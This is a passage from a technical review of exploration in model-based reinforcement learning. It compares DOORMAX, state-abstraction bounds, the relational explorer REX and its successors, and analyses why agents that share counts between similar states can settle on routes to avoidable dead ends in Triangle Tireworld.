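| | 5 × 5 grid (500 states) | 10 × 10 grid (7,200 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Factored R-MAX | 1,676 | 19,866 |
| DOORMAX | 529 | 821 |

The larger grid has 14 times as many states as the smaller one, but DOORMAX needed only 1.55 times as many steps on it, while factored R-MAX needed almost 12 times as many. Factored R-MAX could pool trials across passengers and destinations, but because a wall might be anywhere, it had to learn the effect of driving east or west separately for every square. DOORMAX also learned to cross the first screen of the Atari game Pitfall after 494 actions, using a program that identified objects by colour.

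This efficiency depends on strong assumptions. The environment must be deterministic, and the designer has to supply the terms. If no term distinguishes ice from ordinary floor, DOORMAX cannot represent the difference. DOORMAX also assumes that each effect of an action has only one condition. For example, a door might open only when two switches are both up or both down. After the door has opened in each case, DOORMAX would drop both switches from the condition and predict that the door also opens when one switch is up and the other down.

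The polynomial guarantee also does not count trials in which nothing happens. A door that opens only for one setting of 20 switches may stay shut through a million attempts before the agent sees any effect to learn from. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "no" whenever it is unsure can learn such a condition on $n$ switches with at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ "I don't know" answers. But the guesser must be told when it is wrong. An exploring agent that guesses the door will stay shut has no reason to try it, so it may never find out that it was wrong.

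### One context for everything

A much cruder grouping treats the whole environment as a single context. In *Optimistic Simulated Exploration as an Incentive for Real Exploration*, Danihelka (2009) gave an agent a model that stores only the last change each action caused and predicts the same change in every untried state. If "east" last moved the agent one square east, the model predicts that it will do so everywhere. This prediction is false wherever a wall blocks the way, and it is never corrected, because the model is not updated when an action has no effect.

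The agent used this model only for state-action pairs it had not tried, and used a separate record of outcomes for the rest. It worked on the same 3,277-state grid that Kaelbling and colleagues had used. It started with a demonstration of a 217-step path to the goal and had to find the shortest path, which took 203 steps. Between real steps, it searched for shortcuts in simulation and then tested the promising ones.

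An agent that started with optimistic values and shared nothing between states tried 12,797 state-action pairs before it settled on the shortest path. Danihelka's agents tried between 902 and 3,668 pairs, depending on how they searched, and all found the same path. These results come from one grid without randomness. Danihelka warns that the search that needs the least computation, which looks only a few steps ahead, can miss the best path.

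The model was wrong at every wall, but this did little harm because its mistakes were optimistic. When it predicted a way through a wall, the agent tried to go through, bumped into the wall and recorded the result, which replaced the false prediction. Danihelka points out that pessimistic mistakes are not corrected this way, because an agent that wrongly believes a path is closed will not try it.

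An agent can safely correct an optimistic prediction by acting on it only if it can survive the mistake. The prediction that "east" works on the ice is also optimistic, but the robot would have to slide into the pit to correct it.

### When states are only roughly alike

Real states are seldom exactly alike, so a guarantee that tolerates small differences would be more useful. In *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) relaxed the KWIK definition to allow models that cannot represent the environment perfectly. They showed that an efficient model learner still gives an efficient agent, but that learning can be much slower, even in simple problems.

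Starre (2025), in *Lost in abstraction*, studied a stronger kind of grouping, in which the agent sees only which group it is in. A RAM-Rmax agent, by contrast, shares action effects but still knows its exact position. In one of Starre's examples, a robot carries coffee across a grid of three rows and three columns. If it ignores the rows, it has three states to learn about instead of nine. This does no harm unless there is a bin in the middle row, in which case the robot cannot tell whether the bin is in its way.

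Merging states can also make the agent's samples depend on each other, a problem that several earlier analyses had avoided by assuming independence. Suppose a group contains two states. From the first, an action leads to place B with probability 0.6 and to place C with probability 0.4; from the second, the probabilities are reversed. B always leads back to the first state, and C to the second, so reaching B once makes reaching it the next time more likely. An agent that starts in the first state reaches B twice in a row with probability 0.36. Its overall probability of reaching B on the second trial is 0.52, so if the trials were independent, the probability of reaching B twice would be 0.6 × 0.52, or about 0.31. The usual proofs that an estimate becomes accurate after enough trials do not cover samples like these, which depend on each other and come from different distributions.

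Starre repaired the argument with a theorem about martingales, which allows each sample to depend on earlier ones as long as its expected deviation from the prediction is still zero. He proved that after $N$ trials of an action in a group, the estimated probabilities $\hat T$ satisfy

$$\Pr\big(\lVert \hat T - \bar T \rVert_1 > \varepsilon\big) \le 2^{G}\, e^{-N\varepsilon^2/8}$$

where $G$ is the number of groups and $\bar T$ is the average of the true probabilities in the merged states, weighted by how often the agent tried the action in each. The corresponding formula for independent samples has a 2 in place of the 8, so this guarantee takes about four times as many trials. It also guarantees less than it may seem to. The estimate is close to an average that depends on where the agent happened to go, and that average may describe none of the merged states well.

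With this result, Starre proved that R-MAX can learn from merged states in a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of groups. In return, the agent may lose additional reward, by an amount that depends on how much the merged states differ. For a planning horizon of $T$ steps, the bound on the extra loss in average reward is

$$3\left(T\eta_R + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\eta_T\, G\right)$$

where $\eta_R$ is the largest difference in reward between states in the same group, and $\eta_T$ the largest difference in their probability of moving to any one group. With a horizon of 10 steps, 12 groups and equal rewards within each group, this comes to 1,620 times $\eta_T$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probabilities may differ by no more than about 0.00006 if the extra loss is to stay below 0.1. For a difference of 0.2, the chance of sliding on the ice, the bound is 324, although the average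 reward can never exceed 1. An agent may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem does not promise that it will.

Starre also assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state, whatever policy it follows. Environments with dead ends violate this assumption, so the theorem does not apply to a floor with a pit.

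## Relational rules and shared counts, 2007 to 2012

Relational rule learners use a vocabulary supplied by the designer to describe states, and learn from the agent's own experience which states to group into the same context. These learned contexts can be wrong, and by 2012 agents were using them to decide what they no longer needed to try.

### States made of objects

A relational state lists objects, their properties and the relations between them. For a robot at a table, on(a, b) means that object a is on object b, and inhand(c) means that the robot is holding c. A statement like this, or its negation, is called a literal. With ten objects, a single two-place relation gives 100 possible statements and therefore $2^{100}$ possible states. The agent copes with this number by using rules with variables. A rule about on(X, Y) applies to any two objects in that relation, including objects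 the agent has never seen.

Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, developed a way to learn such rules from examples. Lang and colleagues adopted them under the name "noisy indeterministic deictic rules", and illustrate them with a robot that tries to grab a ball lying on a cube:

$$
\text{grab}(X):\ \text{on}(X,Y),\ \text{ball}(X),\ \text{cube}(Y),\ \text{table}(Z)\ \rightarrow\
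\begin{cases}
0.7: & \text{inhand}(X),\ \neg\text{on}(X,Y)\\
0.2: & \text{on}(X,Z),\ \neg\text{on}(X,Y)\\
0.1: & \text{noise}
\end{cases}
$$

The part between the colon and the arrow is the context. When it holds, the ball ends up in the robot's hand with probability 0.7 and on the table with probability 0.2. Anything an outcome doesn't mention stays as it was. The rule is "indeterministic" because it has several possible outcomes. It is "deictic", which means "pointing", because the action's only argument is the ball, and Y is defined as whatever is underneath it. If such a description fits no object, or more than one, the rule does not apply.

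The noise outcome stands for everything too rare or complicated to describe, such as the robot sweeping all the other objects off the table as it grabs one. The rule gives the probability of noise but does not predict the state that follows. A default rule applies to state-action pairs that no other rule covers or that several cover at once.

Pasula and colleagues tested their learner in a simulated world of blocks with realistic physics, where stacks topple and the gripper is unreliable. The planner used the learned rules to pile blocks as high as it could. A person directing the gripper scored 16.2 on average, and doing nothing scored 9.2. The full learner scored close to the person. Without noise outcomes, the learner had to explain every toppled stack, so it overfitted and scored about the same as doing nothing.

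The learner could also invent new terms, but only from what its sensors reported. Starting from little more than "on", it defined "clear", "in hand" and "height".

### Fit against length

The learner compares sets of rules by a score. For a rule set $\Gamma$, it is

$$S(\Gamma) = \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log P(s' \mid s, a, r_{s,a}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{r \in \Gamma} \text{PEN}(r)$$

The first sum, over the agent's experiences, measures how well the rules predict them, where $r_{s,a}$ is the rule that covers the state-action pair $(s,a)$. $\text{PEN}(r)$ is the number of literals in rule $r$, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for each literal. If $\alpha$ is infinite, the learner keeps only the default rule and treats every experience as noise. If $\alpha$ is zero, there is no penalty for length, so the learner explains each experience as accurately as it can and may memorise chance outcomes.

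Pasula and colleagues work through a small example in which a robot tries three times to put a block on block B1. In the first two trials, B1 already has another block on it. The new block lands on top of that block in the first trial and falls to the table in the second. In the third trial, B1 is clear and the new block lands on it. Pasula and colleagues used a penalty of 0.5. The accompanying table also applies their formula with two higher penalties.

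| Rule set | α = 0.5 | α = 2.5 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule only | −21.0 | −21.0 | **−21.0** |
| One rule for all three trials | −10.4 | **−18.4** | −24.4 |
| Separate rules for covered and clear blocks | **−4.6** | −20.6 | −32.6 |

The learner selects the option with the highest score in each column, shown in bold. At a penalty of 2.5, it would therefore put clear and covered blocks in one context, although they behave differently. The designer no longer defines the contexts but still influences how coarse they are through the penalty, which Lang and colleagues chose for each of their test problems after a rough preliminary search.

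Finding the best rule set is intractable in general, so the learner searches greedily. It starts with only the default rule and repeatedly makes the change that raises the score most, such as adding a rule or dropping a condition. It may stop at a rule set that is only locally best.

Pasula and colleagues also left out exploration. They trained the learner on randomly constructed states, chosen so that the action had a chance of changing something in about half of them, whereas an agent that gathers its own data has no such balanced sample.

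### Counting by rule

Lang and colleagues built their exploration system, REX (short for "relational explorer"), around this learner. Its count function credits a state-action pair with every experience that the same rule covers:

$$\kappa(s,a) = |E(r_{s,a})|$$

Here $E(r)$ is the set of past experiences that rule $r$ covers. As in RAM-Rmax, a pair can therefore be known even if the agent has never tried it.

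Three states show how this differs from older ways of counting. Suppose the robot has visited only State 1.

- **State 1:** Ball o1 lies on cube o2, cube o3 is on the table, and the robot holds cube o4.
- **State 2:** Ball o5 lies on cube o4, cube o3 is on the table, and the robot holds cube o2.
- **State 3:** Cubes o2, o3 and o6 form a stack, ball o1 is on the table, and the robot's hand is empty.

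| Representation | Example of what the agent counts | More familiar new state |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerated | Visits to exactly this state | Neither |
| Factored | Times that o2 was on the table | State 3 |
| Relational | Times that the robot held something | State 2 |

Under an enumerated count, every new arrangement is equally unfamiliar. A factored count tracks individual facts, but only about named objects. Under a relational count, State 2 is familiar because it has the same structure as State 1, with different objects in the roles. If the robot puts o4 on o3 in State 1, it can learn a rule for putting a held object on a clear one. That rule also covers putting o2 on o3 in State 2, but it does not apply in State 3, where the robot holds nothing.

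After each action, REX relearns the rules from all its experience, recalculates the counts, and chooses its next action in the style of either E3 or R-MAX. In both versions, a planner called PRADA looks for promising action sequences by sampling them and estimating their results.

Because the counts depend on the current rules, they can fall when the learner splits a rule in two. A known pair in REX can therefore become unknown again, unlike in R-MAX, where it stays known. This lets the agent recover from a false generalisation, provided that it meets an exception and the learner revises the rule. If the learner does not revise the rule, the exception can instead push the pair towards being known, because the count includes every experience that fits the rule's context, even one that the rule explains as noise.

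Lang and colleagues recognised the risk, noting that the agent has to generalise from states it has visited without any examples of where the generalisation should stop. They also proposed a more cautious count that gives an experience more weight the more it differs from earlier ones, so grabbing the same object repeatedly in the same situation would add little to the count. The system they tested used the simpler count.

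### Building a tower

Lang and colleagues illustrate REX with a robot that has to build a tower from five objects, including two cubes (o1 and o3) and two balls (o2 and o4). The robot can grab any object, or put what it holds on any object or the table. It starts with no rules, follows the E3 version of REX, and treats an action as known after two experiences. It picks at random among equally unfamiliar actions.

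| Step | Action | Result | Rule the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Grab cube o1 | The robot holds o1 | Grabbing an object that lies on something works |
| 1 | Put o1 on ball o4 | o1 falls to the table | Whatever the robot puts down lands on the table |
| 2 | Put on o3, with an empty hand | Nothing | Putting with an empty hand does nothing |
| 3 | Grab cube o3 | The robot holds o3 | None; this confirms the rule from step 0 |
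| 4 | Grab o3 again | Nothing | Grabbing a held object does nothing |
| 5 | Put o3 on cube o1 | o3 stays on o1 | Objects fall off balls but stay on anything else |

By step 2, after dropping the cube on the ball, the robot has learned a false generalisation that perfectly fits its only relevant experience. At step 5 the rule still rests on that one experience, so the robot does not yet rely on it and tries putting something down again. This time the object stays in place. The learner compares the two cases and replaces the false rule with one rule for balls and another for everything else.

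The robot spends the next six actions confirming its rules. At step 7 it knows every action available in its current state and tries to plan a tower, but the rule it needs for stacking is based on only one experience. It therefore plans to reach states where it can test its uncertain rules. The action at step 11 puts ball o4 on cube o3, which confirms the stacking rule and completes the tallest possible tower. The robot has taken 12 actions, four of them covered by the grabbing rule and two by each of the other four rules.

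With a threshold of 1, the robot in the same run would have stopped after five actions with nothing built. One experience of each action would have been enough to make it known, so by step 5 every action would have been known, including putting things down. The false rule implies that no tower is possible, so the robot would have found no plan for building one and had nothing left to explore.

Even with a threshold of 2, the robot needed luck. At step 5 it chose among seven equally uncertain actions. At least three, putting the cube on the table or on either of the two balls, would have confirmed the false rule, and the robot would then have treated that rule as known. It could then have finished testing its other rules and stopped without trying to put one cube on another.

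Lang and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified the example in the robot's favour. The robot usually makes the correct generalisation even when the evidence supports a false one equally well. After step 2, for instance, it could just as well have concluded that putting something on a cube has no effect. They also left out noise and picked informative actions where the robot was supposed to choose at random. The example therefore shows how REX can correct a false rule, but not how often it does.

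### What the guarantee requires

Lang and colleagues proved that the R-MAX version of REX is PAC-MDP under certain conditions. It needs a nearly optimal planner and a KWIK learner, and its count function has to match that learner in two ways:

1. Whenever a pair's count reaches the threshold, the learner's prediction for it must be accurate, with high probability.
2. A pair's count must reach the threshold after a number of relevant experiences that is polynomial in the size of the model.

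The first condition rules out the failure in the tower example, where a false rule would have counted as known after two misleading experiences. The second condition prevents endless exploration.

Lang and colleagues showed that a suitable learner for the rules exists if rules without deictic references or noise outcomes can describe the environment exactly and no two contexts overlap. PRADA must also calculate the results of its plans exactly instead of approximating them.

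The working system meets few of these conditions:

- Its learner is the greedy one, which is not a KWIK learner and may settle on wrong rules.
- Its rules for the robot use deictic references and noise outcomes, because realistic physics requires them.
- PRADA approximates, since exact calculation would take too long with many objects.
- The threshold is 2 in every experiment. Lang and colleagues chose it so that the agent could finish exploring in fewer than 100 actions, and could not derive it from the theory.

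They proved nothing comparable for the E3 version, though they thought a proof probably exists. They defend the working system by reporting that independent runs always converged on the same or very similar rules. This shows that the learner is consistent, but not that its rules are correct, because a learner with a systematic bias would also make the same mistake every time.

### A simulated desk

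The main experiments used a simulated robot arm at a desk with cubes, balls and boxes. Most of these scenes had more than $10^{50}$ possible states. Piles could topple, and the robot could not reach objects that fell off the desk. The robot started with no knowledge, kept its experiences from one round to the next, and failed a round if it had not finished within 100 actions.

Lang and colleagues compared the two versions of REX with three other agents. Flat E3 learned about each complete state separately, factored E3 learned rules about named objects, and relational ε-greedy learned the same kind of rules as REX but explored by acting at random. All five agents used the same planner and variants of the same rule learner, so comparing REX with the first two tests the value of generalising over objects, and comparing it with the third tests the value of the counts.

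In the first experiment, the robot had to put one particular object on another, with eight or ten objects on the desk. Each agent made 50 runs of five rounds, and the scene stayed the same throughout a run. The relational agents succeeded more often and with far fewer actions. With more objects, REX needed fewer rounds than ε-greedy to become efficient.

The second experiment changed the objects and the goal in every round. Both versions of REX were close to optimal after two rounds, while ε-greedy took three or four. The flat and factored agents did not improve, because nothing they had learned applied to the new objects. In a third experiment, the robot had to sort five objects into boxes of matching colours. The flat and factored agents failed, and REX again did better than ε-greedy.

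*Exploration in Relational Worlds*, an earlier paper by Lang, Toussaint and Kersting, gives a clearer idea of the size of these effects. Relational agents needed up to eight times fewer actions than factored ones in the first round of a stacking task. On the hardest task, building a tower on top of a box, the relational agents' success rates were 5 to 25 times higher. Experience also carried over between tasks. REX took about 30 actions to solve its first problem with boxes if it had practised on cubes and balls, compared with 43 to 54 if it had not.

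The earlier paper also tested a version of REX that pursued the goal whenever it could find a plan, even in states that were not yet fully known. When the objects changed every round, this version needed fewer than half as many actions as REX in the first round, but REX caught up afterwards. In crowded scenes with boxes, REX took about a third more actions at first and then did better, because it had explored more thoroughly.

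### Exploding blocks and rescue missions

Lang and colleagues also tested REX on problems from the 2008 international planning competition. Their rules could describe these problems exactly, without deictic references or noise. Most actions in these problems have no effect in a given state, so they barred every agent from repeating an ineffective action until the state changed.

In Exploding Blocksworld, handling a block may permanently destroy something, so even an optimal policy sometimes fails. Each agent made 50 runs of ten rounds each on one problem. The flat and factored agents almost always failed because they had to learn separately for each object which actions did nothing. Both versions of REX clearly beat ε-greedy, succeeding more often and taking fewer actions. Taking fewer actions especially helps here because the blocks have fewer chances to explode.

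The researchers then repeated the test with the correct contexts supplied, so the relational agents had to learn only the outcomes and their probabilities. All of them learned much faster. Much of their earlier exploration had therefore gone into finding out which situations belonged together, something Leffler and colleagues had assumed the agent already knew.

Search and Rescue offers rewards along the way as well as for completing the mission. Over 50 runs of five rounds, the R-MAX version of REX did best overall. The E3 version succeeded about as often but collected less reward, possibly because its exploration plans ignore rewards in known states. Flat E3 did worst. Factored E3 usually beat relational ε-greedy, so systematic exploration helped more on this problem than generalising over objects. The relational agents did not lead as clearly in success rate on Triangle Tireworld, the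 competition's flat-tyre problem.

### Looking for counterexamples

Later researchers kept the rules but changed how the agent explores. In *Incremental Learning of Planning Actions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Petrick (2019) added a measure of the model's reliability and a way to avoid repeating similar failures. In *GLIB*, Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020) argued that REX and similar methods explore too cautiously and too close to where they start. Their agent picks random goals it has never achieved, such as holding a key, and plans towards them with whatever rules it has.

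The agent uses failed plans to correct its rules. In one example, it moves once and concludes that it can move anywhere. It later plans to enter a locked room, fails, and corrects the rule. When it can't find a plan for any of several goals, it takes a random action, which may expose a rule that wrongly makes a goal look impossible.

Chitnis and colleagues tested GLIB on six problems, including Exploding Blocks, and on each one its better variant clearly outperformed REX. In a world of keys and locked doors, GLIB needed up to 100 times less data than the other methods. They also proved that its model eventually becomes correct, provided that random behaviour would keep revisiting every reachable state. Their environments meet this condition because they restart after a fixed number of steps, so a dead end traps the agent only until the next restart.

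Random actions are much less likely to reveal an exception in a larger world. Feng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning*, tested GLIB in a simulated kitchen with up to 2,523 possible actions, where baking two soufflés can take more than 26 steps. GLIB's performance fell sharply. They then gave the agent an oracle with access to the true rules. The oracle first demonstrated each kind of effect, then sent the agent to situations where the agent's rules had the wrong conditions.

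With both demonstrations and counterexamples, the agent consistently learned rules that worked on new tasks. Demonstrations alone were enough only in the simplest test problem, where three sufficed. But the oracle could choose the counterexamples only because it already knew where the learned rules were wrong. Feng and colleagues suggest that future systems could get some of this guidance from large language models, or learn from human teachers.

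## Why shared counts led agents into dead ends, 2012 to 2014

In most of Lang and colleagues' tests, REX succeeded more often when it shared counts between similar states. Triangle Tireworld, a small driving problem, was an exception. There, an agent that learned about each named place separately had the best success rate. Attempts to explain this result showed how generalising can lead an agent into avoidable dead ends.

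### A short road and a safe one

In Triangle Tireworld, a car drives between locations to reach a destination. Each move can cause a flat tyre, with a probability of 0.35 in the experiments by Martínez and colleagues. The car starts without a spare, but it can load one at some locations and use it to replace a flat tyre. The shortest roads have no spares, but some longer ones do. A flat tyre without a spare is a dead end because the car cannot move, even to fetch one.

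Toyer, Trevizan and colleagues, in *Action Schema Networks* (2017), describe a triangular map on which the most reliable policy takes the longest path, along the outside edge. They credit the problem to Iain Little and Sylvie Thiébaux, who asked in 2007 when a planner does badly by ignoring probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post about their work, lists the conditions: several paths to the goal, a choice between them, and a dead end that the agent can make less likely by choosing well. In their simplest example, someone stuck on a roof can call for help, which is certain to work, or climb down, with a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action ignores the fall and climbs down. In Triangle Tireworld, the same planner would ignore flat tyres and take the shortest road.

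A learning agent can make the same choice for a different reason. Suppose the short road takes two moves and the safe road takes four, with a spare tyre at every stop along the safe road. A flat on the last move doesn't matter, because the car has arrived. The table shows the car's calculated chance of reaching the goal by each road, depending on what it has learned.

| What the car has learned | Short road | Safe road |
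|---|---|---|
| Nothing about flat tyres | 100% | 100% |
| Tyres go flat, but not that it can change them | 65% | 27% |
| Tyres go flat, and how to change them | 65% | 100% |

The car chooses the safe road only in the last case. In the first, both roads look safe and the short one is quicker. In the second, the safe road looks worse because it has more moves on which a tyre could go flat, so learning about the danger without the remedy strengthens the car's preference for the wrong road.

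### The test that REX did not win

Lang and colleagues ran the same five agents on the competition's first Triangle Tireworld problem. Each agent made 50 runs of ten rounds. The success rates of all five fluctuated within similar ranges, and factored E3, which learns rules about named objects, did best. The two versions of REX used fewer actions.

REX took fewer actions, which Lang and colleagues counted as an advantage, but this may partly reflect a risky route, because the short road takes fewer moves than the safe one. Martínez, Alenyà and Torras later found, in *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations*, that their own agent needed more actions per round than REX because it chose longer, safer roads.

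Lang and colleagues attributed the success rates to the experience threshold. The agents had few experiences from which to learn when a car gets stranded, and a threshold of 2, which the researchers had not tuned for this problem, made the agents confident too early. This hurt the relational agents most because their rules covered the most situations, so they applied inaccurate predictions more often.

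The explanation is plausible, but the result behind it is weak. Lang and colleagues show the success rates only in a graph. With 50 runs, an agent whose true success rate is 70 per cent could easily score anywhere from 57 to 83 per cent in a given round, so a small lead for factored E3 could be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that REX had no clear advantage here, although it clearly beat the factored agent on most of the other problems.

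### Why the car never learns to change a tyre

Martínez and colleagues put the blame on the shared count itself, which lets an agent stop exploring before it has tried the state-action pairs that the best policy needs. In Triangle Tireworld, this happens as follows:

1. The car makes a few moves. The count credits them to moving in general, so the car soon counts moving as known on roads it has never driven.
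2. During this early exploration, it happens not to get a flat tyre at a location with a spare. It therefore never finds out that it can change a tyre.
3. It plans without this knowledge, so the spares on the safe road seem to be of no use.
4. It takes the shortest road in every round, and sooner or later gets stranded.

The driver cannot discover its mistake on the short road. Each flat tyre there improves its estimate of how often tyres go flat, but it never gets to change one because it has no spare. The agent in the navigation problem of Li and colleagues was stuck in the same way, because nothing on its chosen path contradicted its model, but it did not regularly end up in a dead end as the driver does.

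Martínez and colleagues measured the effect with REX-D, a variant of REX that asks a teacher to demonstrate an action when it cannot find a plan. The teacher can demonstrate a tyre change only if the car has a flat and a spare is available. Otherwise the teacher can only confirm that the car is stranded. With a threshold of 2, REX-D succeeded in 88 per cent of rounds after 15 rounds of practice, averaged over 2,500 runs. Adding a check with the teacher before dangerous actions raised this to 98 per cent.

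The average of 88 per cent may combine two very different groups of agents. If the short road succeeds 65 per cent of the time, as in the illustration, and the safe road always does, about a third of the agents had settled on the short road and the rest had found the safe one. This split would fit the diagnosis, because each agent's later policy depends on whether it happened to have a flat tyre in the right place early on. Martínez and colleagues do not report how many of the failing agents had never changed a tyre, which would have tested this directly.

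The same pattern appeared in a later experiment. In *V-MIN*, Martínez, Alenyà and Torras (2015) ran the R-MAX version of REX and REX-D 250 times each with a threshold of 3. Both failed to find the safe road when they had no flat tyre in the first few rounds, because they stopped looking for a better road once they counted the short one as known.

The two groups emphasise different causes. Lang and colleagues point to the low threshold, which suggests that the agent should make more trials. Martínez and colleagues also mention the threshold, but they focus on the agent's assumption that untried states are like the ones it has tried. If that assumption is false, the agent needs trials in different places, and more trials in the same places will not help.

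### Too few trials

A hypothetical example separates the two causes. If an outcome has a probability of 0.35, the probability that it never appears is 0.65², or 0.42, in two trials and 0.013 in ten.

Suppose a floor has ten squares of ice that behave alike. On each, "east" sends the robot onto a slope 35 per cent of the time, and someone restarts it after every fall. If the robot never slides during its trials of a square, it records that square as safe. The table compares three ways of learning.

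| | Total trials | Average number of squares wrongly recorded as safe | Chance that all ten are wrong | Chance that at least one is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trials on each square, not shared | 20 | 4.2 | 0.02% | 99.6% |
| Two trials in all, shared | 2 | 4.2 | 42% | 42% |
| Twenty trials in all, shared | 20 | 0.002 | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Sharing two trials across all ten squares gives the same average number of errors as learning each square separately, and takes a tenth as many trials. But the robot that learns separately nearly always gets some squares right and some wrong, while the one that shares gets all ten right or all ten wrong.

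Whether separate or shared learning is more dangerous depends on the plan. Suppose the robot can reach the goal by crossing any one of the ten squares, or by a long detour with no ice. The planner picks the quickest route that it classes as safe, so one wrongly classed square is enough to send the robot onto the ice. After separate learning, there will almost certainly be such a square. After sharing two trials, the chance is only 42 per cent. But if the quick route crosses all ten squares, a robot that learned about each one separately will almost certainly have slid on at least one of them, and will take the detour. With two shared trials, there is still a 42 per cent chance that the planner will class the whole route as safe.

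With 20 shared trials, the robot is wrong about the ice in about one in 5,500 cases, whichever route it needs. So when states really are alike, the problem is that the agent stops too early. Sharing makes each trial more informative, but a fixed threshold lets the agent stop sooner instead of using the same number of trials to become far more accurate.

Martínez and colleagues accepted this trade-off in *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations*. They write that the threshold needs tuning for each problem to give good results, but they keep it low so that the robot learns quickly, and try to make up for the resulting overconfidence in other ways. A real robot may need several seconds or even minutes for each action, so trying everything 20 times could take too long.

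### The wrong states in one context

Now suppose only one of the ten squares is ice. The robot never slides on the other nine, which are ordinary floor, but it puts all ten in the same context. If it tries only the ordinary squares, it will predict no risk on the ice, whether it has made two trials or 2,000. If it later crosses all ten squares equally often, its estimate for the whole context will approach 3.5 per cent, a tenth of the true risk on the ice.

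A higher threshold can still help indirectly. If the robot picks squares at random, it has a 7 per cent chance of seeing a slide in two trials and a 51 per cent chance in 20. But only the trials that happen to take place on the ice help, and the robot must then recognise that the ice belongs in a separate context. Lang and colleagues proposed a more cautious count that would encourage more varied trials, but they did not test it.

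Tyre changing can go wrong in the same way. REX, unlike REX-D, has "change tyre" on its list of actions from the start. Suppose it tries the action once before it has a flat and once when it has a flat but no spare. Neither attempt has any effect. Because the rule learner penalises every extra condition, it may well learn that changing a tyre never does anything, and further attempts without a spare would only strengthen this false rule. With a threshold of 2, the rule counts as known even when the car has both a flat tyre and a spare, the one situation in which the action would work. REX could then fail to try it there.

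In *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction*, Ali Taïga, Courville and Bellemare (2018) analysed the two problems separately. They studied an algorithm that has no fixed threshold and instead adds a bonus of $\beta/\sqrt{N}$ to the reward of each state-action pair, where $N$ is the number of trials and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks as $N$ grows, so the agent gradually has less incentive to choose pairs it has tried often.

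When an agent merges similar states and counts its trials correctly for each group, it explores faster but may earn less reward, as in Starre's analysis of R-MAX. Even a small difference between states in the same group can provably make the learned policy suboptimal in some environments. Further exploration does not remove this loss, because the grouping causes it.

They then suppose that the count is wrong. If the agent credits itself with $1/p$ times the true number of trials, the original guarantee holds only with probability

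$$1 - \frac{\delta}{2} - K\left(\frac{\delta}{2K}\right)^{p}$$

where $\delta$ is the failure probability that the designer was willing to accept, and $K$ is the number of group-action pairs multiplied by the number of trials that each one needs. With correct counts, $p = 1$ and the formula gives $1-\delta$. Take $K = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$ as an example. If the agent overstates its evidence by 11 per cent, so that $p = 0.9$, the guaranteed probability falls from 95 to 90 per cent. If it counts every trial twice, the formula gives a negative number, so nothing is guaranteed. Counting too little is much less harmful. An agent that credits itself with only half its trials needs about twice as many steps.

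A designer who knows how much the counts may be exaggerated can compensate with a larger bonus, which makes the agent explore for longer. The larger bonus does not fix a bad grouping. On the floor with a single square of ice, the shared count is correct for the context as a whole, but the robot has no evidence about the ice until it steps on it.

### Grouping and threshold were never tested apart

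The experiments on Triangle Tireworld do not show how much each cause contributed, because changing the grouping also changed the amount of exploration. Lang and colleagues used the same threshold for factored E3 and REX, but the threshold applies to each rule, and the factored agent has separate rules for different named locations. It therefore has to make more trials in total before everything counts as known, and those trials take it to more places. Factored E3 may have done better because it did not apply what it learned on one road to another, or because it drove around for longer and was more likely to get a flat tyre near a spare.

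A better test would give each type of agent several thresholds, such as 2, 5 and 20, and compare agents after the same total number of trials. If REX with a threshold of 20 reliably found the safe road, early stopping would be the main cause. If it still took the short road after many more trials, the cause would be the grouping. The threshold of 3 in *V-MIN* is too close to 2 to show which explanation is right, since an outcome with a probability of 0.35 still fails to appear in three trials 27 per cent of the time. Martínez and colleagues also used a different version of REX in that experiment from the one in their earlier comparison.

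In the earlier comparison, REX-D found the safe road more often than the E3 version of REX, although both used the same count function and the same threshold of 2. Martínez and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's first demonstrations, which took the car along roads with spares. This suggests that where an agent gains its early experience can matter as much as the amount. However, the comparison does not isolate this effect, because the two agents also used different planners and only one had a teacher.

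All these results come from the first problem of a single domain, with three kinds of action. They show that a generalising agent can settle on a route to an avoidable dead end, and they provide a convincing mechanism for this. They do not show how often it happens in other environments.

### When generalising prevents accidents

Generalising can also keep an agent out of dead ends. A robot that has slid off one slope can avoid another it has never touched if it recognises that the two are alike. In the example with ten squares of ice, the robot that tests each square twice slides seven times on average, while the robot that shares two trials across all the squares slides 0.7 times. Sharing 20 trials causes as many slides on average as testing the squares separately, but gives the robot a far better model. Later research on safe exploration uses such similarities between states to prove that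 an agent can avoid dangers it has not experienced.

REX clearly outperformed the flat and factored agents in an experiment on Exploding Blocksworld, even though this domain also has dead ends, because a block may explode when the agent puts it down and destroy the block or table underneath. In the *V-MIN* experiments, REX also converged on the optimal policy, but it needed about 250 more exploratory actions than the agents that could ask a teacher.

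The difference is probably how easily the agent comes across the experience it needs. An agent building with blocks keeps putting them down, so it will see explosions whatever route it takes to the goal, and what it learns from one block applies to the others. The driver needs to have a flat tyre and a spare at the same time, which may never happen if it avoids the roads with spares.

Toyer and colleagues' method shows that generalisation can extend safe behaviour to new problems when the training includes such experiences. Their neural network has a small module for each action and each fact in a planning problem. Modules for the same kind of action share their weights, so what the network learns about changing a tyre in one place applies everywhere, including on larger maps. Toyer and colleagues train it on small problems. For each state the network reaches, a planner computes an optimal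 policy and adds every state this policy might visit to the training data. On the safe road, these include states in which the car has a flat tyre and a spare, because the car can get a flat even under an optimal policy.

A longer paper on the method, *ASNets* (2019), follows a trained network through a small Triangle Tireworld problem. The network reaches the goal and changes the tyre when the car has a flat. Its task was easier than REX's, though, because the planner that supplied its examples already had the correct rules, and the problem description listed which actions were possible in each state. When the car had a flat tyre, changing it was the only action listed.

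## Tracing dead ends to actions and asking a teacher, 2014 to 2017

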